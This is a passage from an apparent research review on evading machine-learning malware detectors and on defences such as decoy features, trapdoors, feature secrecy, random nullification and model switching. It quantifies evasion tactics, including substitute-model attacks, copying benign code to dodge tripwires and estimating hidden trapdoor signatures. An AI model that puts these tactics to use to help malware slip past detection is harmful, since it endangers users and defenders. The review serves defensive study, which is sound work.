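The score helped the attacker less than the features did. EvadeDroid succeeded about seven percentage points more often than informed random choice, and an attacker with complete knowledge of the model succeeded about seven points more often than EvadeDroid.

AdvDroidZero had access to the score but still did slightly worse on average than the blind attacker. It did worse against five of the 13 detectors, all of them neural networks, and the gap was largest for DeepDrebin. One possible reason is that its search commits to unhelpful groups of changes. Another is that every attacker except the blind one had to keep the altered app realistic. The blind attacker could add fragments that the others had to reject, so the 62.3% may be too high for an attacker who wants a plausible app.

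Herzog and colleagues didn't build the altered apps either. They knew which features each fragment adds, including side effects, and calculated the results from those. When Pierazzi and colleagues built altered apps, their tool failed on 10% to 27% of them, and failed more often when it had to add more code. Adding 100 fragments, the limit that Herzog and colleagues describe as a stress test, would probably cause even more failures.

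Even the blind attack greatly reduced overall detection. DeepDrebin's F1 fell from 37.5% without an attack to 22.1% under the blind attack, 11.8% under the informed random attack and 0% under the white-box attack.

### Guessing the wrong features

Attackers more often have a reasonable but partly wrong guess about the features than full knowledge of them or none. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on Android malware. The attacker trains a substitute detector and practises on it to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing, based on an app's current features, whether to add another code fragment (and which one) or submit the app. The attacker then uses the policy against the real detector, which returns only verdicts. After 20 submissions of an app, the attacker gives up on it.

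McFadden and colleagues combined seven types of detector with three feature sets and two training years. This made 42 substitutes and 42 targets, or 1,764 pairs. They also submitted each app once, in the form that had fooled the substitute. The table compares the two methods.

| How the substitute differs from the target | Up to 20 submissions | One submission |
|---|---|---|
| separate training data only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
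| type of detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| feature set | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| type of detector, feature set and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |

Using the wrong feature set lowered the attacker's success rate more than using the wrong type of detector, but losing the detector's verdicts lowered it most. An attacker with the right features and the right type of detector but only one submission succeeded less often than an attacker with neither who had 20 submissions.

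The table probably understates how much not knowing the features hinders an attacker, because the three feature sets overlap. One is the usual 10,000 DREBIN strings. Another keeps DREBIN's other features but replaces the function calls with groups of similar functions. The smallest has 379 permissions, intents and function calls, all of them also DREBIN features. An attacker who practised on the smallest set had learned about only a small part of what the larger detectors use. When an attacker practised on a larger set and attacked the detector with the smallest, many of the additions were features that detector doesn't use. A detector with completely unfamiliar features might be harder to evade, but McFadden and colleagues didn't test one.

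The older attacks, EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero, normally use the target's score, but under the same conditions they had to rely on the substitute's. Over all 1,764 pairs, EvadeDroid succeeded 56.6% of the time and AdvDroidZero 61.5%, compared with 59.4% for random choice and 78.8% for the learned policy. The substitute's score therefore gave these two methods almost no advantage over random choice. EvadeDroid's 89.5% in the benchmark of Herzog and colleagues depended on being able to query the target's real score up to 100 times.

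Careful choice matters more when the attacker can add only a few features. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, attacked a detector that classifies programs by the Windows functions they import. Their attacker knows the features and has similar training data, but doesn't know the model's parameters. The malware imported 111 functions on average, and adding 20 well-chosen ones reduced the share of malware detected from 87.5% to 30%. Choosing functions carefully worked better than adding random functions or the most popular ones at every size they tried, from 5 to 50 additions.

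Dautartas and colleagues also altered real programs and submitted them to VirusTotal, where the attacker doesn't know which features the commercial products use. The number of products that flagged a program fell by 54.5% on average. Some of that drop may not be due to the chosen functions, since any change to a file can stop it from matching an exact signature.

### What a low success rate means

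If random additions often evade a detector, it has a serious weakness, because almost anyone can make them. But a detector that resists random additions isn't necessarily robust. The blind attack evaded RAMDA only 12.2% of the time, while the white-box attacker evaded it 64.4% of the time with the same fragments. RAMDA flags apps whose features form an unusual combination as well as those that look malicious, so random additions may make an app more likely to be flagged where well-chosen ones don't.

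The blind test is a misleading way to compare most of the other detectors. The blind attacker evaded DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, 49.2% of the time and HCC, another neural network, 97.6% of the time. The white-box attacker evaded both every time. An operator might still prefer DRMD if most real attackers are poorly informed, but it would have no advantage against one who obtained the model.

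Testing with single submissions can be even more misleading. In the hardest setting that McFadden and colleagues tested, apps that had fooled the substitute got past DRMD only 4.2% of the time. The learned policy, given up to 20 verdicts, got past it 41.1% of the time.

A weak attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's knowledge. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a Windows detector that converts each program into an image. An attack that altered real programs, guided by the detector's score, succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with more than 90% against a detector that reads a program's bytes directly. They think the image detector did better because it responds mainly to an image's overall pattern and is barely affected by small local changes. A white-box attack that slightly altered every pixel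 succeeded 100% of the time.

The 100% figure doesn't measure the practical danger, because the white-box attack changed only the image, and there may be no working program that produces the altered version. Neither attack is pure feature injection. Still, the 13% figure is clearly not a general measure of the detector's robustness, and an operator who had run only that test would have had no warning of the 100% result.

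### Features the detector has never seen

Defenders don't know all the relevant features either, because malware and benign apps keep changing after training, so 85% of the distinct strings from the test period in Herzog and colleagues' data were new.

This figure overstates how much the detector misses, because it counts every string once, however many apps contain it. A web address that occurs in one app counts as much as a permission that occurs in thousands. A better measure is the share of a typical app's strings that the 10,000-string vocabulary covers. The median share hardly changed, from 28% in the training year to 27% in the test period. Most of the strings that the detector ignores were therefore missing from its vocabulary from the start, because its designers left them out to keep the vocabulary short.

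Ignoring unfamiliar strings helps the defender because many of a blind attacker's additions then have no effect, but it also means that new malicious features add nothing to the score. Suppose an app has one familiar malicious feature with a weight of 1.2 and four new ones that the detector ignores. It scores 1.2, just above a threshold of 1, so adding a single benign feature with a weight of −0.3 is enough to get it through. If the detector instead gave each new feature a weight of 0.5, the app would score 3.2 and the attacker would need to add at least eight such benign features.

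McFadden and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their attack policy succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the same year as the training data, and 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of the time on malware from one, two and three years later. The detectors still recognised all of this malware before the attack, but presumably recognised the newer samples by smaller margins.

A detector can handle strings that were not in its training data in several ways. Feature hashing assigns every possible string to one of a fixed number of bins, but unrelated strings can end up in the same bin and share a weight. Another method groups related functions, so a new function can be given the weight of its group. That works for function names, but web addresses and component names don't have the necessary structure.

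Herzog and colleagues used a text encoder, a model that turns any string into a list of numbers, and compared two versions of a non-monotone neural network. One took only the usual 10,000 strings as input, and the other took every string. Using every string raised F1 from 42.9% to 48.1% when there was no attack. It also gave attackers more options, since the number of fragments with a distinct effect rose from 3,143 to 7,694. Even so, the success rate of informed random additions fell from 63.7% to 54.1%, and EvadeDroid's fell from 86.4% to 71.0%. The rates barely changed for the blind attacker (45.4% to 46.9%) and the white-box attacker (97.1% to 96.5%).

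## Decoy features: how they could work and when they fail

A blind attacker wastes many additions on content that the detector doesn't read. A defender could try to increase this waste deliberately by planting decoy features. Decoys could work in three ways:

- Dilution: the defender mixes decoys with the features that really lower the score, so that the attacker spends additions on content that doesn't help.
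- Tripwire: the defender chooses features that ordinary software almost never contains and treats their presence as evidence of tampering.
- Trapdoor: the defender builds a weakness into the detector on purpose. An attacker who searches for weaknesses finds that one first and produces samples that the defender can recognise.

*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes deception as manipulating an attacker's beliefs so that the attacker makes worse decisions, and adds that each deceptive action must be plausible to the attacker. Whether a decoy works therefore depends on the source of the attacker's beliefs, which could be a list of features, the detector's responses, the model's weights or a collection of ordinary programs.

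A limited literature search found no trial of decoy features on a malware detector. The overview of honeypots (decoys that attract attackers) in *Let Them Steal* (2026) covers network defence and traps for people who copy models, but not malware detectors. The case for decoy features therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments with images, text and computer networks.

### Diluting the attacker's choices

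Suppose a malicious sample scores 2.9 above the threshold, and 200 harmless features have a weight of −0.5 each. The attacker needs six of them, which lower the score by 3. Now suppose the defender adds 1,800 decoys with a weight of 0, and the attacker has a list of all 2,000 features but can't tell the two kinds apart. If K of N candidates are useful and the attacker picks at random without repeats, the expected number of additions needed to collect r useful ones is

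r(N + 1)/(K + 1) = 6 × 2,001/201 ≈ 60.

The decoys make the attack ten times as long. But the attack's length grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, so forcing the attacker to make 600 additions would take about 19,900 decoys, twice the number of features in the usual Android vocabulary.

A feature with a weight of 0 has no effect on the score, just like a feature the detector doesn't read. Decoys with no weight therefore make no difference to a blind attacker, who has no list of the detector's features and already has to choose from a great deal of useless content. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, blind attackers still evaded most of the Android detectors more than half the time. These decoys hinder only an attacker who has obtained the list and believes that everything on it matters.

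Even that attacker doesn't need to identify the decoys if it can add features without penalty. Adding all 2,000 features lowers the score by 100, the same as adding only the 200 useful ones.

The defender can prevent this by giving each decoy a small positive weight w. The average addition then changes the score by

(1,800w − 200 × 0.5)/2,000,

which is positive if w is more than 100/1,800, or about 0.056. The table shows how often random picking would succeed within 100 additions. The middle column is for an attacker who adds 100 features and submits the sample once. The last is for one who sees the verdict after each addition and stops when the sample passes.

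| Weight of each decoy | Average change per addition | One submission | Verdict after each addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| +0.056 | about 0 | 4% | 7% |
| +0.10 | +0.04 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

In this model, decoys with positive weights are much more effective than decoys with zero weight. Something similar happened by accident in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment, where adding random dictionary words raised a message's score.

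However, the protection depends heavily on how many times the attacker can query the detector. At a weight of 0.056, an attacker who sees verdicts and continues until the list runs out succeeds about two times in three, because the score rises and falls and only has to reach the threshold once. At 0.10, a single run almost always fails, but the attacker can restart from the original sample with a different random order, and a few hundred restarts would probably be enough. Needing that many is a serious obstacle if each attempt risks exposure, but a minor one for an attacker running a copy of the product in private.

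An attacker who sees the score can add features one at a time, keeping each one that lowers the score and removing the others. Finding six useful features still takes about 60 tests on average, but the finished sample contains only those six, so it makes no difference whether the decoys weigh 0 or 0.10. The attacker can then reuse the six features in any other sample whose starting score is no higher, so the decoys create extra work only once.

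An attacker with a collection of labelled apps may not need any tests, because they can roughly estimate a feature's weight by comparing how often it occurs in malware and in benign apps. A decoy that occurs in neither would have an estimated weight of zero, so the attacker would leave it out.

### Why copied code avoids tripwires

Decoys with positive weights have to be rare in benign programs, because they raise the scores of those programs too. A benign program that happened to contain 18 decoys, each with a weight of 0.056, would score about one point higher. A tripwire that flags a sample as malware on its own would turn every accidental occurrence in a benign program into a false positive.

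Tripwires work well against an attacker who picks features from a list. If 100 of the 2,000 candidates are tripwires, an attacker who makes 60 random additions has about a 4% chance of avoiding them all. But the attacker has to believe that the tripwires look benign, and one who learns from real programs what benign software looks like will have little reason to believe this.

The following argument makes this conflict precise. It is a deduction and not a published finding. Let q be the share of benign programs that contain at least one tripwire. If any tripwire triggers an alarm, q is also the false-positive rate that the tripwires cause. An attacker who copies all the features of one randomly chosen benign program into the malware picks up a tripwire with probability q, so the tripwires catch this attacker no more often than they raise a false alarm on an honest program. With material from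 n programs, the probability is at most

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Share of benign programs with a tripwire (q) | 1 source program | 10 source programs | 100 source programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

These are upper limits, because an attacker usually copies only a fragment of each program and may leave the tripwire behind. The bottom right figure shows that tripwires could still catch someone who takes code from a hundred programs, but only if the defender accepts false alarms on 1% of benign software. The commercial scanners that Arp and colleagues compared with DREBIN had total false-positive rates of 0.3% or less.

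Attacks of this kind normally copy from benign software. McFadden and colleagues describe transplanting code from benign apps as the most established way to make working Android attacks. Dautartas and colleagues imitated benign software without copying whole fragments. Their method finds which of five categories of benign Windows program a malware sample most resembles, then adds functions that programs in that category typically import. It would seldom choose a feature that almost no benign program contains.

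The limit assumes that the attacker's source programs resemble the software people actually use. A defender might avoid it by publishing marked programs in the collections from which attackers take code. Few people would install them, so the marks would cause few false alarms. If 1% of a collection carried marks in all its code, an attacker who took 100 fragments at random would pick up at least one mark about 63% of the time, but an attacker who took six would do so about 6% of the time. The defender would need to plant around 1,500 convincing programs to reach 1% of a collection as large as the 152,632 benign apps that Pierazzi and colleagues used. The idea is untested, and an attacker could avoid the marks by using only well-known apps.

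### Trapdoors for attackers who search the model

A trapdoor is meant for a different attacker, one who studies the detector. Suppose the defender gives one otherwise useless feature a weight of −3 in the earlier example. A white-box attacker looking for the most effective addition will choose that feature first, because it lowers the score by as much as six ordinary features. A separate check, unknown to the attacker, then flags every sample that contains the feature.

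An attacker who finds out about the check can still use the six ordinary features. If the check fails or the defender forgets to run it, the trapdoor reduces the number of additions needed for evasion from six to one. An attacker who copies code from real programs will probably never come across the trapdoor, whatever its weight.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, tested trapdoors on neural networks that classify images. They wanted to catch attacks that make small changes to an image so that the network gives it a label the attacker has chosen. These attacks usually use gradient descent, in which the attacker repeatedly calculates which tiny change would most increase the network's confidence in that label, and makes that change.

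The defence has three steps:

1. The defender adds a faint pattern to some training images, gives them the label that needs protection, and trains the network on them together with the normal images. The network learns to assign that label to anything containing the pattern.
2. The defender passes many images with the pattern through the finished network and averages the values of its last hidden layer. This average is the trapdoor's signature, S.
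3. For each new image x, the defender compares the hidden values g(x) with S, using the cosine of the angle between them. If cos(g(x), S) exceeds a set limit, the image counts as an attack.

The pattern creates an easy route to the protected label. Gradient descent tends to follow it, so the attacker's image ends up with hidden values like those of a trapdoored image, even though the attacker has never seen the pattern.

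Shan and colleagues tried six attacks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. To protect a single label, they used a trapdoor made of one 6 by 6 pixel square, blended into the image at 10% strength. When they protected every label, they gave each one its own trapdoor of five small squares, so the face recogniser had 1,283 trapdoors.

| Labels protected | Lowest detection rate at 5% false positives | Lowest at 2% false positives |
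|---|---|---|
| One | 93.8% | over 89% |
| All | 94.0% | 88.3% |

Protecting all the labels reduced accuracy on normal images by at most 1.04 percentage points. These results are good against attackers who don't know about the trapdoors, but a false-positive rate of 5% would be far too high for most malware detectors.

Shan and colleagues also showed mathematically that an altered image whose hidden values closely match those of a trapdoored image will very probably get the protected label. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the converse, that every successful attack must follow the trapdoor. The case for the defence therefore relies on how the attacks they tried behaved.

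Trapdoors also caught attackers who had no direct access to the model. When an attacker trained a substitute by querying the protected network, the substitute inherited the trapdoors, and the defence detected over 95% of the resulting attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Attacks prepared on a network without trapdoors succeeded against the protected one at most 3% of the time. These results may not carry over to malware. In the Android experiments of McFadden and colleagues, apps that had fooled a separately trained substitute got past the real detector more than half the time on the first submission. Those detectors had no trapdoors, but a malware author also has an easier task than the image attackers, who had to produce one particular wrong label out of at least ten.

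### How attackers broke the image trapdoors

Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the network but not the check. They also tested the defence against better-informed attackers, and it initially seemed to withstand them. Carlini then defeated the basic version within two and a half hours of first looking at the code (*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, 2020).

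Carlini's first attack searched for a small change to the image that both produced the wrong label and moved the hidden values away from the signature, combining the two goals in one weighted sum. Against this attack, the check's AUC was 0.46. AUC is the probability that the check rates a random attack image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference.

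A weighted sum can use too much of the permitted change on one goal. The improved attack worked on one goal at a time. It pushed the image towards a wrong label when the network gave the correct one, and reduced the image's resemblance to the trapdoor when the label was wrong. It also adjusted each push towards a wrong label to avoid increasing that resemblance. This lowered the AUC to 0.02, and the check caught none of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%. The attack images resembled trapdoored images less than normal images did.

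Keeping the signature secret didn't help much. Because ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, an attacker can generate several and average their hidden values to estimate the signature. The more reliably the trapdoor attracts attacks, the better this estimate will be.

Shan and colleagues included two attacks by Carlini in the final version of their paper and tested possible remedies on the digit recogniser. The attack that used the exact signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defence. When the defender compared only a random 5% of the hidden values, and could change the selection at any time, the success rate fell to about 40%. Using several trapdoors per label helped only slightly against this attack. The attack that used an estimated signature succeeded less than 40% of the time when they combined random selection with several trapdoors. They described these results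 as preliminary.

Bryniarski, Hingun, Carlini and two colleagues (2021) attacked the defence again in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, using a more general form of the alternating attack. They say the defence they attacked included the random selection of hidden values, and they used trained models from its designers. On the object-recognition task, their attack succeeded 100% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. The designers had originally reported a 2% attack success rate under the same limit on image changes. Shan's group confirmed that the altered images escaped detection.

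These results show that a trapdoor gives little protection once the attacker expects one and can calculate how to avoid it. The attackers knew both the network and the check, so trapdoors may still help against someone less informed.

### Trap words in text classifiers

Feature injection can only add features, whereas image attacks can raise or lower any pixel. The closest published test of trapdoors against additions is in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020), which defends text classifiers against UniTrigger, an attack that finds one short phrase to add to any text. On two collections of film reviews, adding two words reduced a classifier's accuracy to below 3%.

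The DARCY defence chooses trap words for each label. To protect the label "positive", for example, it adds trap words to copies of some negative reviews, labels the copies positive, and trains the classifier on them along with the original reviews. The trap words then look like excellent choices to anyone searching the model for words to add. A second network learns to use the values in the classifier's last layer to recognise texts that contain trap words.

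The results depended on how much the attacker knew and how many trap words there were:

| Attacker | One trap word per label | More trap words |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't know about the traps | up to 99% detected | up to 99% detected |
| skips the 20 best candidates at each step | 2% to 51% detected in seven of eight tests | 85% to 100% detected with five |
| knows there are traps and builds a copy of the second network | almost none detected | about 90% with more than five, over 98% with ten or more |
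| has the second network itself | sharp drop in detection | sharp drop in detection |

In the eighth test in the second row, the defence detected 88% of attacks with a single trap word, but it also falsely flagged 80% of normal texts. With five trap words, the false positive rate in the eight tests ranged from 0.1% to 9.3%.

Several trap words helped much more here than several trapdoors did for images. Le and colleagues think this is because UniTrigger keeps finding the same few traps, even from different random starting points, so the attacker misses the others. They leave open whether this holds for other models and data. A different search method that found more of the traps would presumably improve the attacker's copy of the second network.

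The experiment is encouraging for a defender who expects attackers to search the model and who can keep the second network secret. It is weaker evidence for trapdoors in malware detectors, because UniTrigger chooses words by calculating their effect on the model. An attacker who takes whatever code a benign app contains, and keeps it if the verdict improves, doesn't search that way and has no particular reason to select the trap.

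### Decoys in network defence

Network defenders have used decoys for much longer, and researchers have studied how to place them. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, model a defender who can change how machines appear to an attacker. Each machine i has displayed features x_i, such as its operating system, which may differ from its real ones. The attacker gives it a score

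f(x_i) = exp(Σ w_k x_ik),

where w_k measures how attractive feature k is, and attacks it with probability f(x_i) divided by the sum of all the machines' scores. The defender chooses what to display, within a budget, so as to minimise the expected loss.

For example, suppose a network has a database server and a decoy. The defender loses 0.8 if the attacker chooses the server and nothing if the attacker chooses the decoy. If the two look alike, the attacker chooses each half the time and the expected loss is 0.4. If only the decoy appears to run software that the attacker can exploit, and that feature has a weight of 2, the attacker chooses the decoy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and the expected loss falls to about 0.1.

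Shi and colleagues proved that a defender can learn the attacker's preferences from past attacks, even if the attacker falsifies a small share of them. The number of observations needed grows polynomially with the number of features. Choosing the best display is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently, but their approximate method handled networks of up to 200 machines.

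The same approach would be difficult to apply to malware features. The number of observations that guarantees accurate learning grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of features, a factor of 10^20 for a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, although the experiments, which had far fewer features, needed much less data than the guarantee requires. The defender in this model also controls the appearance of every machine in the network, whereas a defender against malware does not control the contents of other people's software. Finally, the attacker in the model chooses a target from its appearance alone, while many malware authors can check each guess against a verdict or a score.

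Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) tested this on a system that slows attackers down in several ways, including mixing false resources with real ones. With 0.3 decoys for each real resource, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to make 1.3 times as many contacts. The test attacker trained a classifier on 1,000 real and 1,000 decoy responses, using properties such as their size and timing. Collecting the data took about 90 minutes, and the total cost was about $45. The classifier was 73% accurate and mistook 27% of real resources for decoys.

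Singh and colleagues conclude that the attacker would skip only 27% of the decoys and save roughly 8% of the cost, but this doesn't agree with their error rates. If the test contained equal numbers of real and decoy responses, as the training data did, the classifier must have recognised 73% of the decoys. The attacker would then contact about 0.08 decoys for each real resource instead of 0.3, but would miss 27% of the real resources.

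A filter with the same error rates would considerably weaken the dilution defence. It would leave 486 of the 1,800 decoys and 146 of the 200 useful features, so collecting six useful ones would take about 26 additions instead of 60. The weight at which the average addition stops helping the attacker would rise from 0.056 to 0.15, which would make accidental decoys in benign programs almost three times as harmful. The defender could respond by changing the decoys, which would force the attacker to train a new filter. Singh and colleagues point out that this favours the defender if retraining costs more than making new decoys. They also say that their system won't deter attackers with effectively unlimited budgets, such as those working for governments.

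Software can already recognise decoys in networks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes classifiers that identify honeypots from their services, traffic and response times, and argues that attackers could use language models to do the same. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists signs that might give away decoys in a cloud account, including similar creation dates, unusual names and a lack of legitimate use. It does not measure how well attackers could use these signs, but warns that an attacker who recognises and avoids a decoy produces no signal. Decoy features might have similar giveaways. For example, comparing a detector's feature list with public collections of programs would easily reveal a string that appears only in the list.

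## Hiding or randomising the features a detector reads

Besides planting decoy features to waste an attacker's effort, a defender can withhold information about the real ones by keeping the feature list secret or by having the detector read a different part of each sample every time. This avoids the giveaways that expose a decoy, because nothing false has to look convincing. But the detector still relies on real features, so an attacker who happens to add the right content can still lower its score.

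### The argument over secrecy

In the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, hiding the detector's features lowered the average success rate of random additions by about 20 percentage points, but attackers who didn't know the features still succeeded more than half the time.

The main objection comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. A key differs between users and is easy to replace, but every copy of a product usually contains the same feature list, so one leak affects all its customers. To replace the list, the vendor has to find other features that separate malware from benign software equally well, and there may not be many. An attacker may not need a leak, since Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers found good words from the filter's verdicts alone.

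This objection is weaker if the detector's design is public but each installation makes a random choice and keeps it secret. The choice then works like a key that the defender can easily replace. Unpredictable tie-breaking in Hamsa would have had a similar effect.

### Anagram's secret partitions

An early example of a secret random choice is Anagram, a sensor for worms and other network attacks. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, describe how it learns from normal traffic by recording every distinct n-gram (a run of n bytes). It then scores each packet by the share of its n-grams that never occurred in training:

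score = N_new / T,

where N_new is the number of new n-grams and T is the total.

Padding lowers this score. If 30 of a packet's 100 n-grams are new, the packet scores 30%. If the attacker adds 900 ordinary n-grams, the score falls to 3%, although the 30 new ones are still there. A worm that padded itself to match normal byte frequencies had already evaded the team's previous sensor, PAYL. But when the team padded that worm with long web addresses from the target site, at least 15% of the n-grams still looked new, and Anagram caught every version.

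To make padding harder still, Anagram can split each packet in a way the attacker doesn't know:

1. Each installation generates a random string of zeros and ones, for example 100 digits long, and repeats it along the packet.
2. The bytes that line up with ones form one part, and the bytes that line up with zeros form the other. Each run of equal digits is at least ten long, so most n-grams survive, and neither part is more than twice as long as the other.
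3. Anagram scores the two parts separately and uses the higher score.

Suppose all 30 new n-grams in the padded packet fall into one half. That half scores 30/500, or 6%, twice the score of the whole packet. An attacker who knew the string could spread the exploit evenly over the two halves and keep both at 3%.

However, splitting can raise the score at most threefold (ignoring n-grams that straddle two runs), because each part makes up at least a third of the packet. An attacker who can make the packet three times as long could cancel this gain without knowing the string.

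The published tests of this method measured its effect on false positives but not how well it stops an attacker. The team tried ten random splits for each n-gram size on 72 hours of web traffic, with the threshold set to catch every attack in the test. The false-positive rate averaged about the same as without splitting but varied more, especially for short n-grams. In a more resource-intensive variant, the sensor trains a separate model for each part. The team reports that this stopped the padding attack on PAYL but gives no figures.

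They also considered an attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. Catching that attacker could mean flagging 10% to 25% of all packets. They suggested sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server instead of blocking them.

### Random feature nullification

Anagram keeps the same secret split for every packet. Random feature nullification makes a new random choice for each sample. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, proposed it for neural networks. It processes each training sample in four steps:

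1. Draw a nullification rate p at random from a normal distribution around a chosen average, such as 80%.
2. Make a mask with one entry per feature. Set a share p of the entries, in random positions, to 0 and the others to 1.
3. Multiply the feature vector by the mask, entry by entry. The vector (1,1,0,1) and the mask (0,1,1,1), for example, give (0,1,0,1).
4. Train the network on the result, then draw a new mask for the next sample.

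The trained detector also applies a random mask to each sample it classifies, with p fixed at the average. This distinguishes nullification from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network only during training.

In the earlier FakeInstaller example, five malicious features give the app a score of 3.55 on a linear detector, and four harmless additions lower it to 0.85, below the threshold of 1. Suppose the detector now applies the mask, deleting each feature with probability ½, and halves its threshold to match. Across all 512 combinations of surviving features, the altered app passes 53% of the time instead of always, but the unaltered app, which the detector used to catch every time, now passes 6% of the time.

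The mask deletes malicious and harmless features at the same rate, so on average it leaves the balance between them unchanged. An attacker can compensate by adding more harmless features. With four more of the same weights, the app would pass about 86% of the time. The attacker can instead resubmit the original altered app. If the detector draws a new mask each time, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 89% of the time. Averaging the score over many masks would make the verdict stable, but in a linear detector it would also restore the original detector exactly.

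Wang and colleagues tested nullification on logs of Windows programs. Each of the 10,000 features recorded whether a particular sequence of one to three events had occurred. They trained on 26,078 samples and tested on 6,000, half of them malicious. The attacker knew the trained network and could add up to ten features to each malicious sample but could not remove any.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered samples | Altered malware still detected |
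|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.99% | 30.00% |
| Dropout | 93.16% | 13.96% |
| Nullification, 10% | 95.22% | 36.46% |
| Nullification, 50% | 93.18% | 51.43% |
| Nullification, 80% | 93.08% | 62.30% |
| Nullification, 90% | 90.88% | 64.86% |

At the 80% rate, which they chose for their main comparison, nullification doubled the detection of altered malware and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. They attribute the small loss to the sparse data, in which most features are absent from any given sample.

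Almost 38% of the altered malware still got through, so they went too far in concluding that nullification makes it impossible to craft a sample aimed at the network. Their analysis also limits the attacker to guessing one random mask and working out the best changes as if that guess were correct. At an 80% nullification rate, the guessed mask hides four fifths of the candidate features from the attacker, and the real mask then deletes about eight of the ten features the attacker adds. An attacker who averaged over many guessed masks would probably choose better features.

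### Does nullification help only against random changes?

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) got much less consistent results in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*. Their comparison appears to use 398 Android apps described by 330 permission features. A quarter of the apps were used for testing, so each figure below is based on only about 50 malicious apps.

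| Attack | Malware missed, no defence | Malware missed, nullification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| Random additions | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Best feature added at each step | 100% | 100% |
| Several well-chosen features changed at once | 100% | 13.7% |
| MalGAN | 77.1% | 100% |

The first row is the most damaging, because a detector that misses 85.6% of unaltered malware is useless even when no one attacks it. It is also hard to reconcile with the second row. Random permissions shouldn't make malware so much easier to detect, so the network presumably behaved very differently from one run to the next. Podschwadt and Takabi say the results "vary quite a lot" and that this is to be expected from a random defence. The small set of features may have made things worse, since the mask can easily remove all of an app's informative permissions when it has only a few.

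*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) cites this comparison for the claim that nullification is effective only if the attacker also changes features at random. Podschwadt and Takabi don't say this, and their figures only partly support it. Nullification did nothing against the attack that adds the best feature at each step, but it reduced the success of another carefully aimed attack from 100% to 13.7%. The undefended network already resisted random additions, so nullification had little to improve.

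The arithmetic doesn't support the claim either, because a mask deletes a well-chosen feature as often as a random one. The outcome depends more on how far past the threshold the attacker can push the score, and a skilled attacker can push it further. Experiments by Rashid and Such themselves are better evidence against nullification. Rashid and Such applied it to four types of detector and found no significant improvement, especially against their strongest attacker.

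### Switching among models

A moving-target defence keeps several models and regularly changes which one gives the verdict. The attacker may know all the features but can't tell which model will read them. StratDef, the system that Rashid and Such designed, works in four stages:

1. The defender trains a range of candidates, including decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Some of them also train on altered malware.
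2. The defender simulates attacks of different strengths and scores each candidate by its accuracy, F1 and AUC, minus its false-positive and false-negative rates. StratDef keeps either the top five candidates or the best one of each type.
3. An optimiser gives each model a probability. The simplest strategic method uses ranks, so four models would get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.
4. For each new sample, StratDef picks one model at random with these probabilities and returns its verdict.

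Switching keeps the attacker from knowing which model to prepare for, but it can't make StratDef better than its best model against a given sample. A sample that evades only the last two of those four models passes 30% of the time, whereas the top model alone would always catch it. An attacker who can submit that sample five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. A sample that evades all four models always passes.

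Rashid and Such tested StratDef on Android apps from DREBIN and on SLEIPNIR, a set of Windows programs. Their main attacker knew the features and the training data but not the models, so it trained substitute models to attack. It could only add features on SLEIPNIR, but could also remove some on DREBIN. When every sample was altered malware from the strongest attacker, StratDef detected up to 52.6% of it on DREBIN and 100% on SLEIPNIR. On DREBIN, an ordinary neural network detected 7%, and majority voting among StratDef's models detected at most 30%.

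However, single models trained on enough altered malware detected more than 50% on DREBIN and more than 90% on SLEIPNIR. StratDef's collection could include such models, so much of its strength may come from their training rather than from switching between them. StratDef did worse when it chose among its models with equal probability. The defender also tuned StratDef's probabilities on the simulated attackers' samples, so the results are probably better than they would be against an unfamiliar attack.

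A separate test avoided this problem by using an attack that StratDef wasn't tuned for. The attacker saw only StratDef's verdicts and trained a substitute model on them. At most 19% of the resulting samples evaded StratDef on DREBIN, and fewer than 1% did on SLEIPNIR.

### Later attacks on moving-target defences

Rashid and Such then tried harder to break such systems, including their own, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in its final form in 2025. They attacked StratDef and three systems first designed for images:

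- DeepMTD makes variants of one neural network and replaces them when it is idle.
- Morphence also uses variants of one network, but replaces them after a set number of queries.
- MTDeep chooses among its models with probabilities that it calculates from a game between attacker and defender.

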